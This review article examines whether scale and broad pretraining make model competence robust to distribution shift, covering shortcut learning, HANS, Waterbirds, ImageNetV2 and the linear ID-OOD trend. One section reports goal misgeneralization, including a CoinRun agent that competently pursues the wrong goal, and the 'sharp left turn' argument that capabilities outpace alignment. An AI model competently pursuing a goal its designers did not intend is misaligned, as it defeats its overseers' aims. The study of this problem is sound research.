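# Do Scale and Broad Pretraining Make AI Competence Robust to Distribution Shift?

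## What it means for competence to carry over to new conditions

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Almost every deployed system faces it. For example, a hospital may use diagnostic software on images from its own scanners when the software was trained on images from elsewhere, and a fraud filter trained on last year's payments may be used to screen this year's. Researchers want to know how much of a model's measured skill remains after such a shift, and whether larger models with broader training data keep more of it.

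### What a test score covers

A distribution here is a rule for how often each pairing of an input with its correct answer occurs. The training data come from a distribution p(x, y), where x might be a photograph and y its label. Developers draw a sample from p, fit the model to part of it and test the model on the rest. Because the held-out items come from p and played no role in the fitting, accuracy on them is a sound estimate of accuracy on further data from p. If a model gets 95% of 10,000 held-out items right, its true accuracy on p is within about half a percentage point of that figure, at the 95% confidence level.

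This number is the model's in-distribution (ID) accuracy. Nothing in the calculation bears on data from some other distribution q. Accuracy there, on data from a different source or of a different kind, is out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, and someone has to measure it separately. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) uses the name "shift gap" for the difference between the two. (A related measure, effective robustness, asks whether OOD accuracy is higher than a model's ID accuracy would lead one to expect.)

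*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard account of why performance can drop when conditions change. Training searches a family of functions for one that scores well on the training data. Often two settings of the model's parameters both score well there but disagree on other inputs. Which one training finds depends on the architecture's inductive biases and on chance factors such as the random starting values. The learned function may rely on a shortcut, a decision rule that works on the training data and ordinary test data but fails under new conditions.

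### Kinds of shift

Suppose a company trains a classifier on photographs of German road signs. It scores 99% on held-out photographs, and a carmaker installs it in cars for export.

Swedish warning triangles have a yellow background where German ones have white, and for months of the year there is snow on them. The pictures look different, but each still has the label a German driver would give it. This is covariate shift, in which the input distribution q(x) differs from p(x) while q(y | x), the correct answer for a given input, stays equal to p(y | x). The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates it with a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photos and then has to sort cartoons.

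Suppose moose warning signs are rare in the training data but common where the classifier is used. The class frequencies q(y) have changed, but each class looks the same as before, so q(x | y) = p(x | y). *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) calls this prior probability shift, which is also known as label shift. A classifier that assigns blurred images to the classes that were common in training will now misclassify more of them.

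Next, the car crosses to Britain. A white disc with a red ring and the number 50 means a limit of 50 kilometers per hour in Germany and 50 miles per hour in Britain. If the label is the permitted speed, the same picture now has a different correct answer, so q(y | x) itself has changed. This is called concept shift. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) ranks it as the hardest kind of shift for any system that learns from examples, because no learner can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between input and answer. The German photographs don't show the British rule, so the system needs other information, such as which country it is in.

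Two more cases do not fit the formulas well. First, suppose the training data show plates with hours of the day only under speed limits, but abroad one hangs under a moose warning. This is formally a covariate shift, but it deserves separate treatment because both parts appear in the training data and only their combination is new. Handling such cases correctly is called compositional generalization. Second, the carmaker might ask the system to decide which of two contradictory signs applies. The system was never trained on that task, and the classifier's list of possible outputs does not include the answer.

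Real shifts usually involve several kinds of change at once. *TableShift* treats almost every real shift as an unknown mixture of changes in inputs, frequencies and meanings.

In *TSCLIP*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2024) trained traffic-sign classifiers on Chinese and Slovenian signs and tested them on eight other datasets, using 46 categories that most countries share. ResNet50, a standard image network, averaged 51.9% accuracy, with 74.4% on Belgian signs and 21.2% on American ones. People are a demanding standard of comparison. *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany* (2021) assumes that someone who knows only Austrian signs understands a German one at first sight.

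Some of the same researchers later pooled signs from around the world into about a million training images. In *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026) removed each target dataset from this pool, along with other images from the same region, before training. ResNet50 then averaged 89.0% on ten held-out targets, against 92.6% on the ordinary test split, and reached 90.7% on American signs. The rise from 21% in the earlier experiment to 91% can't be credited to broad data alone, because the two experiments also differ in their categories, test images and training recipes. The 89.0% and 92.6% come from different images, so the small difference between them doesn't isolate the effect of the shift. A model tested on Belgian signs may also have trained on German and Polish signs of much the same design.

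### A ladder of novelty

The kinds of shift describe what changed in the data. Sorting tests by how far the new material differs from the training material makes it easier to compare evidence from image classifiers, language models and game-playing agents.

| Rung | In the traffic-sign case |
|---|---|
| New samples from a known source | More photographs of German signs from the same cameras |
| New source of a familiar kind | Swedish signs, with other colors and other frequencies |
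| New combination of familiar parts | A known plate under a known warning, a pairing absent from training |
| New regularity or task | The number 50 now counts miles; the system must settle a conflict between signs |

An ordinary held-out test covers only the lowest level of novelty. The levels are ordered by what is new, which does not predict how much accuracy a model will lose. For example, American signs are only a new source of a familiar kind, yet ResNet50's accuracy fell to 21% on them. A model might well score higher on an unfamiliar combination.

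Where a test falls on the ladder also depends on the model's training data. Swedish signs are a new source for a model trained on German signs, but only new samples for a model whose training data already included Sweden. Researchers could check which case applied when training sets were small and purpose-built, but current practice has made this much harder.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and contamination

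Developers now usually build a model in two stages. Pretraining trains it on broad data, often text or captioned images from the web. Fine-tuning trains it further on one task, either by adjusting all of its parameters or by fitting only a small classifier on top of the unchanged model. Zero-shot use applies the pretrained model to a task without training it on that task's examples.

CLIP, an image-and-text model that OpenAI released in 2021, can classify images zero-shot. Pretraining on captioned images teaches it to turn images and text into vectors (lists of numbers) that point in similar directions when an image and a text belong together. To classify a sign, the user supplies a short text for each category, and CLIP picks the category whose vector makes the smallest angle with the image's vector. In the 2024 tests, CLIP's average on the eight foreign datasets rose from 19.6% zero-shot,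 far below ResNet50, to 72.3% after ordinary fine-tuning on the Chinese and Slovenian signs, far above ResNet50.

That 72.3% may not show skill on unseen kinds of sign, because CLIP's pretraining images came from all over the web and may have included foreign road signs. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) distinguish two ways a supposedly new test can fail to be new. The training data may contain the test items themselves or near copies (sample contamination), or other items of the supposedly unseen kind (domain contamination).

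For years researchers trained image models on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labeled images, nearly all of them photographs, and used sketches and paintings as the out-of-distribution (OOD) test. This was reasonable because ImageNet has very few such renditions. A strict automatic classifier finds that they make up at least 0.4% of its training images. In a web collection of some 200 million captioned images, the same classifier finds at least 7.9%, or about 16 million. An earlier cleanup had removed images that closely resembled the test items, which dealt with sample contamination but left about 12 million renditions in place. A model trained on the cleaned collection had therefore still been trained on many sketches, though not the ones in the test. According to *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025), models trained on web-scale data have probably already been exposed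 to most existing domains.

If the training data included the conditions being tested, whether that spoils the result depends on the purpose of the test. A carmaker wants its cars to read signs correctly and has no reason to object if the training data included those signs. It needs to know the coverage, meaning how much of the range of conditions met in use the training data represent. A researcher who wants to know what a model does with something new needs tests outside that coverage.

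### Losing competence and pursuing the wrong goal

An agent can fail in new conditions without losing any skill. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) uses the term goal misgeneralization only when an agent keeps its capabilities out of distribution but pursues the wrong goal. In a capability generalization failure, the agent does nothing sensible.

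Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a simple platform game with program-generated levels. The agent starts at the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns the game's only reward, worth 10. The training levels varied in nearly every other respect, but the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. When the experimenters then placed the coin at random, the agent still got past the enemies and obstacles skillfully, but it generally ran past the coin and continued to the right-hand end. When they made the end wall permeable, the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there, which suggests that it had learned to move right rather than to go to the wall. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

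Langosco and colleagues also give a formal criterion, which compares how probable an agent's path is under a mixture of goal-seeking policies and under a mixture of arbitrary mechanical ones. If reward is low and the goal-seeking mixture fits better, they class the failure as one of goal. In a small grid world, this method assigned a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed to a policy that walked reliably to the goal's old location, and 0.07 to one that got stuck after its starting point changed. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

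The same agent can lose its competence in one new situation and competently pursue the wrong goal in another. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed that bot expertly and accumulated negative reward, doing worse than if it had stood still. The two failures also need different remedies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that giving an agent a better model of how the world works should reduce incompetent behavior, but if its learned sense of reward is biased, it will also plan more competently toward the wrong goal.

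The question here is whether competence is robust to distribution shift, so CoinRun counts as a case where competence carried over. This is harder to judge for classifiers, as Langosco and colleagues concede, and a wrong label under shift is best treated as lost competence. The word "capable" is also loose. Shah and colleagues provisionally call a model capable of a task if a little tuning would make it perform well. Someone who has to rely on the system as soon as conditions change needs the stricter standard of accuracy without any adjustment.

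### Who needs the answer

Users of deployed systems have the most direct need for competence that carries over to new conditions, because in many applications nobody can collect training data that match the conditions of use. Others want it for what it would reveal about machine intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) separates skill at a task from the ability to acquire skills. Skill at chess is evidence of that ability in a person, who had to learn the game, but not necessarily in a machine, because developers can produce any level of skill with unlimited training data or built-in knowledge. Chollet therefore wants tests whose tasks are unknown to both the system and its developers. He considers unseen levels of the video game CoinRun only new points from a known distribution, so handling them is the weakest form of generalization.

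In *A central AI alignment problem*, the AI-risk researcher Nate Soares predicts that AI systems will at some point start to work very well far outside their training, but that their alignment, the fit between their aims and their designers' intentions, will not keep up. He argues that many different training situations teach the same lessons about accurate and useful thinking, so capabilities converge toward a common form, while nothing comparable constrains the objective. The review *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* describes the dispute that followed, including Beren Millidge's opposite thesis that alignment generalizes further than capabilities. Much of that dispute is about goals, but evidence about distribution shift bears on Soares's separate premise that competence will carry over that far.

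Soares's main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection never selected for skill at rocket engineering, yet people reached the Moon. Other species offer less encouraging cases. Some aquatic insects lay their eggs on roads and buildings, which reflect polarized light more strongly than streams do, and the eggs die. *The influence of potential stressors on oviposition site selection* presents this as perhaps the most compelling example of an ecological trap. The comparison has limits, since one could equally say that the insect competently pursues the wrong target. Resemblance to something familiar can help as well as harm. *Comparative cognition for conservationists* describes animals that flee unfamiliar predators because they look like known ones, and turtles and seabirds that die from eating plastic because it looks like prey. Learning may rescue a population when selection is too slow,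 according to *Win-stay/lose-switch, prospecting-based settlement strategy may not be adaptive under rapid environmental change*, but in some traps an animal makes only one choice in its life cycle and so cannot learn from a bad one.

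## Shortcut learning: tests that show which cue a model uses

Several decision rules can give a model the same in-distribution (ID) accuracy. To find out which one a model has learned, researchers build test items on which the rules give different answers.

### Why ordinary test sets miss shortcuts

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a toy example in which they trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new images with the same layout. When the positions no longer matched the classes, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned where each shape appeared rather than what it looked like.

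They sort decision rules into four sets, each contained in the one before:

1. All possible rules, including useless ones such as answering "star" whenever the picture contains a white pixel.
2. Rules that fit the training images. Some of these fail on held-out images from the same source, which is ordinary overfitting.
3. Rules that also work on held-out images from the same source.
4. The intended rule, which keeps working when conditions change.

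A shortcut belongs to the third set but not the fourth. In the toy task, the third set contains at least three rules: classify by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller than the stars).

A larger ID test set would not separate these rules. If two rules disagree only on inputs that have a total probability of ε under the training distribution, their ID accuracies differ by at most ε. In the toy task, ε is zero for the shape and position rules. Changing the shapes' positions in the test set separates these two rules, and changing the shapes' sizes exposes a rule that counts pixels.

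The training data also can't show which rule people intended. That has to come from somewhere else, for example from the network's design. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere in an image, could not have used the position shortcut. (Why training so often settles on a shortcut when a better rule is available is a question for theory.)

Geirhos and colleagues recommend out-of-distribution (OOD) tests that have a real shift, a clear correct answer and a low success rate among current models. The last condition makes sense for diagnosis, but it means that low scores are partly a result of researchers choosing tests that current models do badly on, and they do not show how often a model will fail in use.

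### Images with conflicting shape and texture

An object's texture and shape normally indicate the same class. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether image classifiers use texture or shape. They first removed the texture, leaving black silhouettes or outlines, and networks did much worse than people. But silhouettes and outlines also look quite unlike ImageNet photographs, so the networks might have failed because the style was unfamiliar.

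The researchers therefore made images in which shape and texture indicated different categories, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They used style transfer, a technique that redraws one picture with the surface appearance of another. They made 1,280 such images from photographs of objects and textures, using only photographs that all four of the networks under test had classified correctly. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then chose one of 16 categories, following instructions that favored neither shape nor texture.

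The score is the number of answers that matched the shape, divided by the number that matched either the shape or the texture. People scored 95.9%. ResNet-50, the standard image network from the traffic-sign experiments, scored 22.1%, and the other three networks scored between 17.2% and 42.9%. These percentages leave out the many answers that matched neither cue, so they are not accuracies.

The training data explain much of the difference. A network modified to use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right ImageNet class among its top five guesses 70.0% of the time, so a model can do well on ImageNet with very little information about shape. Geirhos and colleagues then repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which made texture useless for predicting the class. The patch network's top-five accuracy on the repainted images was only 10.0%. A normal ResNet-50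 trained on the repainted images gave shape-based answers in 81% of the conflict cases, compared with 22% when trained on the original images.

This ResNet-50 also coped better with almost every kind of image distortion except blur, though it had not trained on any of them. Its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was lower, at 60.2% against 76.1%, but training on both versions and then fine-tuning on ImageNet brought accuracy to 76.7%. So the architecture was able to use shape all along, but little in the original data required it to.

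### Sentence pairs on which word overlap misleads

A similar design works for language. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second. The standard dataset MNLI contains about 393,000 training pairs, which crowdworkers wrote. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models trained on it were relying on three rules of thumb:

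- **Lexical overlap:** answer "entailment" if every word of the second sentence occurs in the first. This fails when the doctor paid the actor and the second sentence has the actor paying the doctor.
- **Subsequence:** answer "entailment" if the second sentence is an unbroken run of words from the first. This fails on "The doctor near the actor danced", which contains "the actor danced".
- **Constituent:** answer "entailment" if the second sentence is a complete grammatical unit of the first. This fails on any clause that follows "if".

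These rules are usually right in MNLI. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs that support the overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. The counts for the constituent rule were 1,004 and 58.

Their test set, HANS, has 30,000 pairs generated from templates. Each rule gives the right answer on half of its pairs and the wrong answer on the other half. The strongest model they tested was BERT, which was pretrained on a large body of text and then fine-tuned on MNLI, where it scored 84%. On HANS, BERT got 95% to 99% of the pairs right when the rule gave the right answer. When the rule gave the wrong answer, BERT's accuracy was 16% for lexical overlap, 4% for subsequences and 16% for constituents, compared with 50% for guessing. A model that found the sentences confusing would have made mistakes on both kinds of pair, so scores this far below chance are good evidence that BERT was following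 something close to the suspected rules.

People do not show this pattern. Crowdworkers were almost equally accurate on both kinds of pair and got 76% right overall. Three linguists averaged 97%.

BERT had probably learned the grammar this task requires during pretraining, since other work had found that it handles subject-verb agreement well, which requires telling subjects from objects. Yet it scored 0% on pairs that swap the subject and the object. McCoy and colleagues conclude that MNLI's examples did not make clear how that knowledge applies to inference. Broad pretraining can therefore give a model relevant knowledge that it still doesn't use after fine-tuning on narrow data.

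When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, BERT's accuracy rose to about 100% on all parts of HANS and did not fall on MNLI. They then repeated the experiment with some sentence types left out of the added data, and in some cases BERT improved on the omitted types too. But when they left out pairs in which a passive first sentence entails the second, and kept pairs in which it does not, BERT got every pair of the omitted type wrong. It had apparently learned a new shortcut, that a passive sentence means "no entailment". On a separate set of comparative sentences from other researchers, the added data raised accuracy from 28% to 73% on short misleading pairs, but only from 26% to 33% on long ones.

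### Accuracy on the worst-served group

Cue-conflict images and HANS require special test items. Another approach divides ordinary data into groups according to whether the suspected shortcut works, and reports accuracy for each group. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) does this with Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting birds cut from photographs onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images.

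Suppose a test contains 1,000 pictures in roughly these proportions. One hypothetical classifier uses only the background, and another uses both the bird and the background.

| Group | Pictures | Correct, background only | Correct, bird and background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 730 | 730 | 726 |
| Waterbirds on water | 220 | 220 | 209 |
| Landbirds on water | 38 | 0 | 30 |
| Waterbirds on land | 12 | 0 | 7 |
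| All | 1,000 | 950 (95.0%) | 972 (97.2%) |

The first classifier uses no information about the birds and still averages 95%. The second averages 97.2%, but it correctly classifies only 7 of the 12 waterbirds on land, or 58%. Even if it got all 12 wrong, its average would fall by less than a percentage point.

These rare groups become important when the mix of backgrounds changes. If half the birds of each type appeared over land and half over water, the second classifier's accuracy would drop to about 86%, even though its accuracy within each group would not change. Overall accuracy is the sum of q_g × a_g, where a_g is the accuracy on group g and q_g is that group's share of the new data. This weighted average can't be lower than the smallest a_g, the worst-group accuracy, for any mix of the same groups, as long as the pictures within each group stay the same.

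The measured results are close to this example. After ordinary training, ResNet-50 averaged 97.3% accuracy on Waterbirds but only 60.0% on the worst group. On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces in which blond men are rare, it averaged 94.8% at recognizing hair color but only 41.1% on the worst group. The networks correctly classified at least 99.9% of the training images in every group, so they had learned the rare training cases but did not generalize from them.

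Sagawa and colleagues also tried a training method that minimizes error on the worst-performing group. It made no difference on CelebA as long as the network could fit all of its training data. Combined with a strong penalty on large parameter values, which prevents a perfect fit, it raised worst-group accuracy to 84.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA, while average accuracy fell by about one percentage point. Ordinary training with the same penalty gave worst-group accuracies of 21.3% and 37.8%, lower than without it. The method needs a group label for each training example, so someone must already have identified the shortcut.

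### Whether larger models rely less on shortcuts

Making a model larger does not always stop it from using such rules. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, found that making a network much larger than needed to fit its training data can raise its error on minority groups while lowering its average error. (A spurious correlation is a statistical link between a cue and a label that does not hold in general.) They explain that networks tend to learn rules that leave fewer examples to memorize. A network that uses the background has to memorize only the exceptions, about 240 images in Waterbirds, which is easy for a large network. The effect depends on how rare the minority groups are and how clear the spurious cue is.

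Discarding part of the majority group solved the problem for these large networks, but giving minority examples more weight in training did not. A large network may thus do better on its worst group with less data, if the removed data supported the shortcut. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) places the 2020 result in the setting where training gives minority groups extra weight, so that result may not hold for every training method. The paper also proves, for a regression model, that using a spurious cue can improve ID performance. Developers who choose between models by ID score may therefore pick one that uses the cue.

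ViT-22B, a 2023 Google vision model with 22 billion parameters, classifies cue-conflict images mostly by shape, unlike the ImageNet networks of 2018. This doesn't contradict the 2020 experiments, which enlarged the network but kept the skewed data. ViT-22B differs from ResNet-50 in architecture and training data as well as size, so its preference for shape can't be attributed to size alone. That preference also doesn't show that the model would ignore a misleading background.

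Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) give the most detailed comparison of language models by size in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* Their Shortcut Suite includes HANS pairs and altered MNLI pairs, some with an irrelevant truth such as "and green is not red" added to the second sentence. They gave each model the task directly (zero-shot), with three solved examples (few-shot), or with an instruction to reason step by step.

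Zero-shot, GPT-4 got 100% of the misleading lexical-overlap pairs in HANS right, compared with 16% for BERT. But HANS had been public since 2019, so GPT-4's training data may have included it. Adding the irrelevant truths to MNLI pairs still lowered GPT-4's zero-shot accuracy from 85.6% to 54.3%. Step-by-step reasoning raised this only to 58.3%, or to 67.3% with solved examples as well.

The next table gives accuracy, in percent, on the pairs where the constituent rule is wrong. LLaMA2 is a family of models from Meta, and B stands for billions of parameters.

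| Model | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Step by step | Step by step with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2 7B | 25.4 | 33.1 | 34.1 | 42.1 |
| LLaMA2 13B | 0.8 | 12.1 | 41.7 | 32.6 |
| LLaMA2 70B | 34.9 | 1.6 | 25.3 | 38.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 40.2 | 9.3 | 35.3 | 22.0 |
| GPT-4 | 80.0 | 92.0 | 94.0 | 88.0 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that larger models are more prone to shortcuts in zero-shot and few-shot settings. In this table, LLaMA2's few-shot scores fit that conclusion, but its zero-shot scores do not, because the 13B model did worst and the 70B model did best. They also report that step-by-step reasoning notably reduces reliance on shortcuts. Many of their results support this, but in this table it lowered the zero-shot scores of LLaMA2 70B and GPT-3.5.

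The few-shot decline is also less clear than it looks. LLaMA2 70B answered "entailment" almost every time, so it got 99.6% right on pairs where the constituent rule works and 1.6% right on pairs where it fails, an average of about 51%. The 7B model got 55.9% and 33.1%, an average of about 45%, so its better score on the misleading pairs does not mean it understood the sentences better. On lexical overlap, by contrast, the average over both kinds of pair fell from 71% for the 7B model to 52% for the 70B model.

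In the newer LLaMA3 models, going from 8 to 70 billion parameters raised zero-shot accuracy on unaltered MNLI pairs from 62.2% to 74.5% but lowered it on misleading constituent pairs from 40.1% to 11.1%. With step-by-step reasoning, the smaller model scored 68.6% on the misleading pairs and the larger one scored 71.6%. This suggests that the larger model could do the task but often didn't when it answered directly.

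Some of this reliance on shortcuts comes from the solved examples in the prompt. Three ordinary MNLI examples lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy on misleading lexical-overlap pairs from 83.8% to 38.7%, while examples from the shortcut datasets raised it to 90.3%. The survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites numerous studies in which larger language models relied on shortcuts as much as smaller ones did, and sometimes more. One explanation it discusses is that larger models learn more from the examples in a prompt, including their misleading patterns.

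All the models tested in the Shortcut Suite date from 2023 and 2024, so these percentages shouldn't be read as estimates for current systems. They do show that size alone did not reliably prevent shortcut use, and that how a user prompts a model can matter as much as which model they choose.

### Benchmarks that rank methods differently

Researchers have proposed many training methods to reduce the use of spurious cues, and usually judge them by worst-group accuracy on datasets such as Waterbirds. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared the rankings from different benchmarks. In published results for 22 methods, scores on Waterbirds and NICO++, another image benchmark, were negatively correlated, and the best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++.

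They propose three conditions for a valid benchmark. Ordinary training should do clearly worse on some groups than on others. Different methods should get different scores. And benchmarks that are difficult for the same reason should rank methods similarly. To check this last condition, they measure how much of a benchmark's difficulty comes from the spurious cue:

K = log [ P(correct labels in the worst group | reweighted model) / P(correct labels in the worst group | ordinary model) ]

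The reweighted model trains with extra weight on small groups, which penalizes it for using the cue. A high K means the extra weight helps a lot on the worst group, so the cue was causing much of the difficulty. K is 1.32 for Waterbirds and 2.39 for CelebA, but −0.47 for NICO++, which suggests that NICO++ is difficult mainly for other reasons.

ImageNetBG, which tests reliance on image backgrounds, meets none of the three conditions. MNLI, which many researchers use to test reliance on negation words, fails the third. Bell and colleagues stress that MNLI's creators did not design it for this purpose.

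These disagreements limit what a new record on one benchmark can show. A higher score on Waterbirds is evidence that a method helps when a strong, known background cue misleads the model, but the method may not help with other kinds of difficulty. The same caution applies to claims that larger models have overcome shortcuts. K also depends on the model, so a dataset that is hard for ResNet-50 because of its backgrounds may be hard for another model for a different reason, or not hard at all.

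Bell and colleagues suggest choosing a method by computing K for the new dataset and taking the method that does best on the valid benchmark with the closest K. In their trials, this beat the usual practice of averaging over all benchmarks on six of eight datasets, though often by small margins. On Waterbirds, for example, worst-group accuracy rose from 84.8% to 86.7%.

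## Accuracy before and after a shift, compared across many models

Diagnostic tests show which cue a model uses, but researchers pick them partly because current models fail them. To learn how much accuracy models usually lose when the data change, researchers have compared many models' scores on pairs of ordinary test sets, one from the training source and one from elsewhere.

### Two rebuilt test sets

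A second test set made the same way as the first is about the mildest shift one can arrange. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made one for ImageNet and one for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. They returned to the original sources (the photo site Flickr for ImageNet, the Tiny Images collection for CIFAR-10) and followed the documented search and labeling steps. The new ImageNet set, called ImageNetV2, has 10,000 images, and the new CIFAR-10 set has 2,000.

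Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the best model dropped from 83% to 72%. Its accuracy on the more lenient top-five measure fell from 96% to 90%, a loss equal to about five years of progress. These drops are too large to be due to chance, since the sampling error with 10,000 images is at most about one point.

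Accuracy on the new test images was close to a linear function of accuracy on the old ones, 1.11 × old − 20.2 for ImageNet and 1.69 × old − 72.7 for CIFAR-10, so each point gained on the old test brought more than one point on the new one. None of the models in the published summary moved by more than three places in the ranking. These results are evidence against the suspicion that a decade of tuning against the same test images had inflated the scores. If it had, the newest models, which came after the most rounds of tuning, should have gained little on the new images. Recht and colleagues concede that tuning could have lowered every model's accuracy on the new images by the same amount, which this comparison wouldn't detect.

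They think it more likely that the new images were slightly harder. Crowdworkers had looked at grids of candidate images and selected those that showed a given class. The share of workers who select an image, its selection frequency, is a rough measure of how easily people recognize it. Recht and colleagues built three correctly labeled test sets from the same pool of Flickr images. Average accuracy on ImageNetV2, the set that matched ImageNet's selection frequencies, was 11.8 points lower than on the original test. It was 3.2 points lower on the set that required a selection frequency of at least 70% and 2.1 points higher on the set of the most often selected images, so a choice about data cleaning changed accuracy by about 14 points.

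Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that part of the ImageNetV2 drop is a statistical artifact. With only about ten workers per image, selection frequencies are noisy. If eight of ten workers select an image from the unfiltered Flickr pool, which probably contains many poor images, it has a fair chance of being a mediocre image with a lucky score. An ImageNet image with the same score probably has a higher true frequency, because ImageNet had already passed a quality filter. Matching the two sets on noisy scores therefore lets harder images into ImageNetV2. With 40 workers per image, Engstrom and colleagues measured average frequencies of 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNetV2. After they corrected for the bias, only about 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

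The size of the drop is therefore poor evidence that image classifiers are fragile. The stable ranking of the models doesn't depend on that size, because every model was evaluated on the same new test.

### The linear trend

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) examined how far this regularity extends. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbor classifiers to modern neural networks. For each pair of data sources, they trained models on one source, measured accuracy on that source (ID) and on the other (OOD), and plotted each model's OOD accuracy against its ID accuracy.

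Raw percentages can't follow a straight line over their whole range. The CIFAR-10 formula above would give a model with 40% on the old test an accuracy of −5% on the new one. Miller and colleagues therefore rescaled both axes with the probit transform, Φ⁻¹, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. It turns an accuracy of 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.7% into about 2. This stretches the ends of the scale, so that going from 98% to 99% is a slightly longer step than going from 50% to 60%. The linear trend is then

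Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = u · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + v

where u and v depend on the pair of datasets and are the same for all models.

This table shows the effect of the rescaling on the CIFAR-10 scores published by Recht and colleagues. The last column is the difference between the two rescaled accuracies.

| Model | Old test | New test | Drop in points | Drop after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 0.45 |
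| Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 | 0.47 |
| VGG | 93.0% | 84.9% | 8.1 | 0.44 |
| cuda-convnet | 88.5% | 77.5% | 11.0 | 0.44 |
| Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 0.45 |

The weakest model lost more than four times as many percentage points of accuracy as the strongest, but all the models lost about the same amount on the probit scale, which adjusts for how close accuracy is to 100%. Recht and colleagues had described the better models as more robust because their accuracy fell less, but most of that advantage disappears with this adjustment.

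Miller and colleagues found that a line fit the results closely for several quite different shifts. R² is the share of the variation in rescaled OOD accuracy that the line accounts for, so an R² of 1 would mean every model lies exactly on the line.

| Training data | What differs in the OOD test | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Rebuilt test set (ImageNetV2) | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | Rebuilt test set (CIFAR-10.2) | 1,060 | 0.997 |
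| CIFAR-10 | Images taken from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Rendered household objects | Altered lighting and texture | 39 | 0.975 |
| Wildlife photos, after pretraining on ImageNet | New camera locations | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photos only | New camera locations | 63 | 0.536 |

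Changing a model's size, optimizer, regularization, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it. The amount of data ranged from 1% to 80% of the CIFAR-10 training set, and R² was 0.99 in each of these experiments.

For these shifts, a larger network or more data from the same source raises OOD accuracy, but only by as much as the gain in ID accuracy predicts. Someone choosing between models for such a shift could therefore pick the one with the highest ID accuracy.

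Pretraining on data from a different source had mixed effects. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 or satellite images scored higher on both tests and stayed on the same line. Those fine-tuned on wildlife photos followed a different line from networks trained on those photos alone. Miller and colleagues conjecture that ImageNet's varied viewpoints help with new camera positions, whereas satellite images are always taken from directly above. When they tested ImageNet networks on CIFAR-10 without fine-tuning, the results were above the usual line, and CLIP's were slightly above it.

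### Effective robustness

If OOD accuracy normally rises with ID accuracy, a high OOD score alone doesn't show that a model is unusually robust to the shift. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two imaginary models. Model A's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% under the shift, and model B's falls from 90% to 76%. B has the higher OOD accuracy, but it loses 14 points while A loses 5.

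To separate the two effects, they define the effective robustness of a model f as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

where acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted test, and β(x) is the shifted accuracy that the trend predicts for a standard accuracy of x. They fit β to models trained without any special robustness method, after rescaling the accuracies with the logit, a close relative of the probit.

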